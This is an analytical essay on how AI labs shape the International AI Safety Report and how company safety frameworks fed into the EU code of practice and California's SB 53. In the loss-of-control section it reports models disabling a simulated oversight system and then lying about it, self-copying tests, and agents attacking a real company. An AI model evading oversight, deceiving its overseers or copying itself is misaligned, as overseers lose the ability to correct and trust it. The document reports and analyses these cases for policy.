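Most governments have no institute that can test a frontier model and no agreement with a lab that would let them test one. The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing they have to shared technical advice. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and which precautions work, but makes no policy recommendations. Labs supplied much of the direct evidence in its account of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, though their researchers, who know the newest models best, did not write the report.

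### The mandate and the editions

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a report on frontier AI. DSIT, the British technology department, later described the mandate as calling for an "international, independent, and inclusive" report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on its taskforce's advisory board, to chair the work.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was an interim version for governments, released in May 2024 in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter updates came out in October and November 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, using research from before December 2025.

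A yearly report is slow for this subject. The writers finished the first full edition, an assessment by 96 experts, on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a model it had not yet released. In response, Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had become more capable since his team assessed the risks. He also said there was no public information about how o3 performed at real work.

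### Who has the last word

Thirty-three writers drafted the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the nominees of governments and international organisations, senior advisers (mostly academics), and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers and Bengio adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

The nominees, who form the Expert Advisory Panel, do not always act as specialists. Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of Ireland's research funder, represented the country on the panel for the first two versions of the report. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he described his role as connecting Irish AI experts to the report.

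The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report and gives the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. He and the secretariat first try to get the panel to agree, and members who still object may have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix. The interim version has a page for differing views, but the contents lists of the two full editions show no such page.

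Company reviewers can object to a passage, but they can't block it or insist that the report print their objection. These rules give Bengio far more power over the report than any lab has. He had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and had asked the Senate for licensing, so anyone who thinks the report exaggerates the risk of catastrophe has more reason to examine his choice of writers than the companies' comments.

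Outsiders cannot tell what those comments changed, because none of the editions includes them or the writers' replies. Anthropic is listed as a reviewer, for example, but its comments could have led to a few corrected figures or a rewritten page. The lists also name companies rather than people, so readers cannot tell whether a lab researcher or someone from the policy staff did the reviewing.

Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, provide the secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises Bengio on whom to appoint. The AI Security Institute depends on the labs for access to their models, and some of its leaders used to work at labs, so the labs could influence the report indirectly through the secretariat, though there is no evidence that they have. In his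 forewords to the interim version and the first full edition, Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing to the writers' complete independence.

### Counting the contributors

The table counts the contributors named in each edition, using the employers listed there. The first row includes the lead writers and, in the first two columns, the scientific lead.

| Role | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
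|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17 | 30 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Panel nominees | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| People in the rows above whose listed employer is a frontier lab | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Industry reviewers (organisations) | none listed | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society reviewers (organisations) | 4 thanked for comments | 19 | 30 |
| Informal reviewers (individuals) | none listed | none listed | 71 |

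Of the 33 writers in 2026, 18 worked at universities or research institutes and 12 at think tanks, nonprofits or testing organisations. Two were independent and one worked for a British government research agency. Japan's panel nominee worked for Sony, which is not a frontier lab.

AI companies contribute to the report as reviewers. When the interim version appeared, the UK government said that the full report would also take evidence from industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. Other industry reviewers in 2026 included IBM, the consultancy Deloitte and smaller developers such as Cohere. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition but is not listed for 2026. The 30 civil society reviewers outnumbered the companies, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology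 industry.

An official from the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the first two versions, but the 2026 edition names no American nominee. The United States, where most of the leading labs are based, therefore had companies reviewing the draft but, as far as the list shows, no government representative.

Former AI company employees helped write the report. Girish Sastry, whom the 2026 edition lists as independent, used to work at OpenAI. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a team at Anthropic, and he co-wrote at least four of the Anthropic papers in the reference list. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, worked at Google until 2023. Among the other advisers, Pascale Fung advised on the first two versions before she took a job at Meta, and Paul Christiano advised on the interim version before he joined the American testing institute.

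The 2026 edition names 71 informal reviewers but doesn't list their employers. Some currently work at AI labs. Allan Dafoe is at Google DeepMind, and James Manyika is a senior executive at Google. Dafoe and three other informal reviewers, Markus Anderljung, Ben Garfinkel and Jess Whittlestone, also co-wrote the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues that proposed testing models for extreme risks. A reader would have to look up every name to discover these links, and printing an affiliation beside each one would have taken little effort.

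The contributors also include well-known sceptics. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton was a senior adviser to all three versions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was a writer in 2025 and 2026. Kapoor and two other writers of the 2026 version, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. The biology section cites that paper three times for reasons to doubt the danger. Nick Frosst and Sara Hooker, who also co-wrote it, worked at Cohere at the time, so company staff contributed to the sceptical literature too.

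A critic could make a better case about the 12 writers from think tanks, nonprofits and testing organisations. About half of them work for groups that focus on extreme risks or the long-term effects of AI, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They may share many assumptions with the labs' safety teams, even without financial ties to a lab. Those assumptions were probably challenged, since the other writers included 18 academics and the advisers included Narayanan, though Bengio chose both the writers and the advisers.

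### Interests that the lists leave out

Under the 2024 rules, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing", but there is no procedure for declaring interests and no explanation of when someone should step aside. The rules were supposed to be reviewed before any further report. The UK government page that hosts them, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), changed in July 2025, but only to update the list of panel members. No later rules on conflicts of interest appear to be public.

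The contributor lists give people's employers and a few job changes, but not their shares, consulting work or research funding, so a reader can't tell whether a writer who used to work at a lab still owns part of it. The same British department had made Ian Hogarth sell his shares in AI companies and had published the arrangement. Writers of a scientific summary have much less power than the chair of a testing institute, so compulsory sales would be excessive, but a short public declaration from each writer would be reasonable.

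Funding can matter as much as employment. Bengio's note about o3 included a chart with the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that employed two of the report's writers, created the problems with money from OpenAI and disclosed this only around the time OpenAI announced o3. The funding doesn't make the score wrong, but it gave an outside organisation's test a financial link to the company whose model it measured, and a list of employers would not show that link.

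Other interests are unrelated to the labs. By 2026 Bengio's affiliations included LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop AI that does not pursue goals of its own. The section on loss of control describes this approach as a possible way to make AI safer and cites a paper with Bengio as first author. He is also first author of four other sources cited in that section, including the report's previous edition. Leading researchers in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work, but a declaration would cover this kind of interest.

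### Where the evidence comes from

The reference list shows the labs' role better than the contributor lists do. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a source if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for AI companies. In the section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 different sources have an asterisk. In the section on loss of control, meaning situations where people cannot regain control of an AI system or could do so only at extreme cost, 14 of the 81 do.

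Five company papers lack asterisks: Google DeepMind's articles on AlphaFold and AlphaMissense, two models used in biology, and three Anthropic papers in the loss-of-control section. The table below adds these to the company total and sorts the remaining sources by publisher. It counts each source once per section.

| Publisher | Biological and chemical risks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 20 | 17 |
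| Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association | 2 | 0 |
| Governments and international bodies | 3 | 4 |
| Think tanks, nonprofits and outside testers | 8 | 5 |
| Academic journals, conferences, books and preprints | 48 | 55 |
| Total | 81 | 81 |

AI companies published about a quarter of the sources on biological and chemical risks and a fifth of those on loss of control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published at least 17 of the 20 company sources on biological and chemical risks and 14 of the 17 on loss of control. The last category, which includes preprints, overstates the role of universities, because government institutes, nonprofits and testing organisations also publish their research as preprints. For example, staff at the British Institute wrote *RepliBench*, a test of whether models can copy themselves.

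A simple count of sources also doesn't show how much the report relies on each one. Many of the academic papers in the biology section concern medical research, specialised tools for designing proteins, or general defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI companies matter much more as sources on the narrower question of whether today's chatbots would help an attacker. The section cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 eight times, more than any other source. A chart shows leading models approaching or passing expert scores on tests related to weapons, and all four of its sources are documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

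The same Anthropic system card is the section's main evidence that a model can give real help. Anthropic reported results from uplift studies, which compare people who have access to an AI model with people who have only the internet. Models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies by the think tank RAND and by OpenAI had found little or no effect, and their results were mostly not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues note that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants and quickly went out of date. They also think larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results.

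These are sensible qualifications. But the report introduces Anthropic's work only as a recently published study, so a reader who misses the asterisk would not learn that Anthropic was reporting a result about its own technology. The labs had also partly funded another uplift study, through the Frontier Model Forum, but its results were not yet available when the report was finished.

Outside testers contributed more to the section on loss of control. Apollo Research ran the experiment in which models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The British Institute found that models could not reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

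Outsiders can run experiments like these because they only need to use a model and watch what it does. In biology, a realistic experiment could be dangerous or illegal. This probably explains the difference between the two sections better than the writers' attitudes to industry do.

The labs also influenced how the section on loss of control defines its subject. The writers cite two papers on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, both published by Google DeepMind. One is the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which Bengio co-wrote. Most leading developers now test their new models for various abilities of this kind, so the labs helped write the list and also produce many of the test results. The section's account of how the setting affects the danger comes from outside the labs. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and colleagues proposed looking at how critical the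 surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do.

### Tracing one claim to the system cards

The 2026 edition's list of main developments since the previous edition, near the front, includes the claim that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The executive summary repeats this claim in slightly different words, and neither passage gives a source.

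The biology section does, and all five of its sources for the claim are documents that companies published about their own models. Two are from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google. A box then explains what each company decided:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as having "High" capability, the level at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It called this a "precautionary approach" because it lacked "definitive evidence".
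- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Its tests had not clearly shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further tests would.
- At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added more safeguards.

The summary accurately reflects Anthropic's explanation and is close to OpenAI's. It fits Google's less well, because a warning that a model is approaching a danger level is different from a test that fails to rule out danger. Combining the three makes it seem that the companies reached the same finding, when each had applied its own policy to its own tests.

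Outsiders can confirm that a model has new safeguards by trying to get past them, as British testers regularly do. It is much harder for them to check the claim that the lab's tests could not rule out danger. Weak tests can't rule out anything, so the claim could describe a very dangerous model or a fairly harmless one that the lab tested badly. It is also unclear whether a lab's interests would lead it to overstate or understate the danger. Extra safeguards cost money and annoy customers when they block legitimate questions, but a reputation for building powerful models is good for business.

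Outside testing gave some support to the companies' caution. In one test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon takes much more than answering such questions, including equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues mention these barriers and describe the evidence that AI would help in the real world as mixed.

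The International AI Safety Report also explains why better evidence is scarce. Studying weapons directly might break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments may classify relevant data, and companies report their results in varying detail or withhold them. It concludes that current tests could overestimate or underestimate the danger. A minister who reads only the summary will learn that substantial uncertainty remains, but not that every source for the claim about safeguards is a company document.

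The summary concentrates on whether a model could help a novice, which is a reasonable worry because there are far more novices than experts. But researchers disagree about whether AI would mostly help beginners or make existing experts more efficient, and the biology section mentions this disagreement only briefly, among the gaps in the evidence. The focus on novices deserves more attention than it gets, because a test designed around beginners could miss the greater danger if it came from trained biologists working faster.

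The International AI Safety Report was even more cautious about loss of control. It stressed that the most alarming behaviour occurred in laboratory settings, that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that experts disagreed about whether such scenarios were plausible. It judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, partly because agents lost track of long tasks.

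Some of that is now badly out of date. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only five months after publication. People regained control, so this was not loss of control as the report defines it, but the target was a real company, not a simulated one. If the labs' evidence had biased the report towards alarm, it would more likely have overestimated what agents could do than underestimated it.

### The narrower second edition

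Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation. Their main reasons were that careful analysis is especially useful where the science is most uncertain, and that other bodies, including a new UN panel with a wider remit, could cover the rest. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out frontier risks but also mentioned fairness, privacy and human rights.

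The change removed the separate sections on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Together these had filled nearly 40 of the roughly 95 pages on risks in the 2025 edition. The writers kept the sections on fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, reliability, loss of control and jobs, and added one on human autonomy.

The report's scope had drawn criticism before this decision. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues praised how much the project had achieved in a short time, but criticised its original design for its narrow scope and limited set of stakeholders. The growing list of reviewers partly answers the complaint about stakeholders, but the second edition narrowed the scope further.

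There is no evidence that any lab asked for the change, although several of the missing subjects are commercially awkward for the labs. Copyright holders are suing them, competition authorities worry about their market power, and communities object to the energy and water that their data centres use. The new edition does cover intimate images made without consent, which the labs' own lists of dangers tend to neglect. Its section on autonomy discusses companion apps with tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness, and early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. A lab that wanted to keep embarrassing subjects out of the report would probably have objected to that section too.

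A more serious concern is that the subjects Bengio and colleagues concentrated on, where the science is least developed, are also those where company evidence is hardest to replace. Researchers can study market concentration through sales and investment figures, and copyright through court records and published datasets. They can test a released model for bias without its maker's help. Companies hide some of the relevant facts, such as their energy use and much of their training data, but outsiders have other sources. By contrast, outsiders often have only the lab's account of an unreleased model's ability to help with a weapon.

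They could fairly reply that governments most need help here, and that a shorter report is more likely to be read. But the report's title still implies an assessment of AI safety in general, and officials in small countries may have no other technical summary. Those who want its assessment of copyright or privacy have to go back to the January 2025 edition, which is almost two years old.

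## Company safety policies in EU and Californian rules

Yoshua Bengio's international report makes no policy recommendations, but he also helped write European rules for AI companies. Those rules and a Californian law, both from 2025, are built around frontier safety frameworks, policies in which labs were already promising to test for dangerous abilities and guard against them. The idea went from a nonprofit and one lab into both sets of rules in about two years, and it changed at each step.

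### One threshold in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic adopted the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The company loosely modelled it on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

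The rule on self-copying worked like this:

1. Threshold: the model succeeds at half of a set of tasks that cover basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world.
2. Test: Anthropic checks for this whenever the model's "effective compute" (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) has grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements.
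3. Safeguard: before training such a model any further, Anthropic must have security good enough that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to steal it, and that even a state could do so only at significant expense.

Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered before the security was ready. Because a model could cross the threshold after one test and before the next, Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, wider than the fourfold gap between tests.

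This was unusually specific for a corporate promise, but Anthropic kept every decision for itself. It chose the tasks and ran the tests. If it concluded that a test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. Its board had to approve policy changes, but nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. Anthropic also admitted that testing for dangerous abilities was a new area of research and that its tests were not comprehensive.

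The general idea came from people who knew the labs well but did not work for one. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the nonprofit team that became METR, with "originating and spearheading" the wider framework behind its policy. Paul Christiano was developing that framework with the team, and both advised Anthropic on the tests for self-copying.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

By May 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul that month, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to publish them too. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks, unless reduced, would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if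 it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. More companies had signed by February 2025.

The Seoul commitments kept the thresholds, safeguards and promise to stop from Anthropic's policy, but each company chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for ignoring them. The commitments left out the details an outsider would need to check whether a company was keeping its word, such as how often to test and what score counts as dangerous. However, companies had now made the promise to governments, so legislators could argue that they were only asking for what companies had already agreed to do.

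### Who drafted the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. By default, these duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission describes in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way.

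The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, none of whom was working for a frontier lab. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures for reducing risk. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, chaired the risk assessment group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who has written critically about the power of technology companies, chaired the governance group.

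Several of the nine had already worked on frontier AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar had done so for the British government, and Markus Anderljung had co-written both of the 2023 papers that used much of the vocabulary Britain later adopted. Lab researchers had also written parts of those papers, so their ideas could be familiar to the drafting team even if their labs had no seat on it.

Nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, companies, member states and civil society groups, took part in drafting the code, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants could comment on the third through an online survey until 30 March, as the chairs explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose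 AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

In each round of drafting, the Commission invited companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Other participants mostly had to submit their questions through an online tool, where the questions competed for votes. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops amounted to privileged access. They also thought the companies had used this access to weaken the code.

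The Commission justified the workshops by saying that model makers were the code's main addressees, and said it would share minutes with all the participants. The first point is reasonable, because only the companies can explain whether a test would take a week or six months. But a company can exaggerate how hard a rule would be to follow, and someone outside the room cannot challenge a claim they read about later in a summary. The Commission could have addressed this by requiring written objections from companies and publishing them in time for others to reply.

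The change in how the drafts treated discrimination fits the campaigners' complaint. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but by the third draft it was no longer a risk that every signatory had to assess. The labs' frameworks also leave discrimination out. The change is defensible because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can also discriminate. The chairs may have reached that view independently of the companies.

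OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is one of the largest of these companies, so its refusal suggests that the workshops did not give the companies control of the text.

### What the code added

The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. The first is to adopt a framework, whose basic structure resembles that of Anthropic's policy. A company sets measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It describes the protections each tier would require. It may go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

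The European Commission's code is stricter than the Seoul commitments. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's first policy focused on misuse and autonomy and left misinformation to other teams, and OpenAI's current list of tracked capabilities omits manipulation, so the code's chairs did not simply copy either company. Signatories must also consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights.

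The code also requires companies to give the Commission their full frameworks and, around the time of each model's release, a report on its risks. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The last exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators, especially if a company offers them little time or poor access and they turn the work down.

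The company still decides which level of risk is acceptable. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has read the whole document, so a company that sets a reckless threshold has to defend it to them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

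The public gets much less information than the Commission. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. An independent researcher checking whether the Commission is too lenient will often have to rely on what signatories choose to put in their system cards.

### The scientific panel

The Commission's staff may not be able to tell a good safety test from a poor one, so the AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects members for their technical expertise and must consider gender and nationality balance. Under rules the Commission adopted in March 2025, the panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

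The Act requires members to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, which rules out current lab researchers. Members must also declare their interests publicly. This is stricter than the rule for the International AI Safety Report, which has no public declarations. The independence requirement may exclude some of the people who know most about the newest models. How well it works will depend partly on how the Commission treats former lab employees and academics with research funding from a lab.

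The panel advises the Commission on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks. It can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model below the computing threshold should still count as a systemic risk. The working group that advised California's governor on frontier AI in 2025 described this power as a way to keep up with fast-moving science.

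The Commission does not have to act on an alert. The panel cannot demand documents from a lab, but it can ask the Commission to request them, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full enforcement powers to follow up an alert. The panel therefore has a way to get evidence that no lab has selected, which British and American testers lack, but its members get access to a lab only if the Commission is willing to send them.

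### The labs disagree over SB 1047

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models came before the EU code. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required companies to write safety plans before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

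Wiener argued that his bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing", according to techyes' *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. The labs disagreed about whether this was true and whether they wanted a state to enforce those commitments.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He cited a letter to Wiener from Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Kwon wrote almost nothing about whether the bill's tests and safety plans would work, the question on which a lab had the most useful evidence. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint.

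In a letter in July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted companies to decide what their safety plans contained, and the state to punish them mainly for failing to publish a plan, failing to follow it or lying about it. In return, a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for the damage, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing their own policy, and found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse.

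That is a good argument against detailed rules, though it also leaves the most important decisions with Anthropic. It is weaker because the labs' plans are not the only source of knowledge about what works. A state could also have learned this by hiring experienced people, as Britain did, or by letting outside auditors compare several companies' plans and report which protections were failing.

Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes. In August, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Citing the company's work with biodefence and cyber experts, Amodei warned that AI could allow serious misuse within as little as one to three years. Newsom had to take much of this on trust, as senators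 had when Amodei testified to them.

### Employees and former employees

Executives and policy staff wrote the letters from OpenAI and Anthropic, but some of the people who built and tested the models took a different position from their employers. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

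The statement is useful evidence because signers who still held jobs or shares at a company that opposed the bill were acting against their financial interests. It also undermines any claim that the tests were technically impossible. But the signers were a small share of the labs' employees, and some no longer worked there. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, had left Google the year before. People who feared catastrophe were also more likely to sign, so the statement doesn't show what most lab researchers thought.

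William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they argued that developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in promises to the White House and in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would make companies prove they were keeping those promises and hold them accountable if they weren't. Saunders and Kokotajlo also disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested.

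Saunders and Kokotajlo supported this with examples that OpenAI's executives would have been unlikely to volunteer. They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures, and that it had made departing staff sign away their right to criticise it or risk losing shares worth millions of dollars. If a company has broken its own safety rule before, legislators have a reason to put that rule into law. They also have a reason to protect whistleblowers, because outsiders would have struggled to learn about the breach without them.

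Other businesses lobbied hard against the bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto, complaining of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability regardless of fault. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, praised the bill, as its supporters noted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. In September 2024, the labs held at least three different positions on the bill, and their staff held a fourth.

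### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill that month. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had asked for this outcome, but Newsom rejected its main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

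He then asked three people to lead a working group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) lists two lead writers, also from Stanford and Carnegie, along with the senior advisers. None of the leaders or lead writers came from a frontier lab.

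The leaders did have other ties to industry. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI start-up, World Labs, whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which also fought the bill. Chayes had spent more than 20 years at Microsoft. None of this shows that their advice was slanted, and the group's conclusions did not particularly favor AI companies. But describing the group as academic and therefore independent omits these ties.

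The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted companies to publish their safety practices and test results, outside experts to evaluate the models, and companies and users to report incidents.

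The report compared AI with tobacco, where companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Labs know the most about their models' risks, so the group wanted them to share that information with policymakers and outside experts. Under this approach, governments would still depend on the labs for information, but the labs would be legally required to provide it.

### How far SB 53 followed the report

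Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored the bill, and unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported it.

California's law requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the company must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft and whether it uses outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model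 helping with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 follows the working group fairly closely on transparency. Companies must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and companies and the public can report incidents. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law, a protection the group had suggested legislators consider.

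California's SB 53 departs from the working group's report by not requiring independent verification. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester hired by a lab has weaker protection than one on its staff. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and listed their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the same round of changes, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

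The revenue threshold departs from the report too. The working group had warned against rules based on a company's size, because small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted this warning when they opposed the bill. They represented the report accurately, though a rule that covered smaller companies would have drawn more opposition.

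Anthropic's July 2024 letter lets readers check how much of what the company wanted ended up in the law. The middle column uses Amodei's account of SB 1047 after the August amendments.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their safety plans contain | Mostly, but with a duty of reasonable care and compulsory audits | Yes, within a list of topics |
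| Scrap the proposed state AI division | Yes, but some powers moved to another agency | No new regulator |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Whistleblower rules still too broad for Anthropic | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No | Yes |
| Make companies share liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | Yes | No |

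SB 53 included nearly all of Anthropic's requests on this list that would reduce companies' burdens. It left out the liability rule, which would have added a burden and which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Other businesses had wanted many of the same changes, so the overlap doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused them. But lawmakers did have an alternative to the 15-day deadline, since the bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 kept 72 hours.

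### Whose rules are they?

The table below compares the four main texts.

| | Anthropic's policy (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | Each company | Each company, with four compulsory risks | Each company, within the law's definition of catastrophe |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Don't develop or deploy | Don't proceed unless the risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's framework promises |
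| Outside testing | Experts try to defeat the safeguards at Level 3 | Explain any outside role | Required, with exceptions | Explain whether and how the company uses it |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public, with exceptions | The Commission in full, the public sometimes in summary | The public, with redactions |
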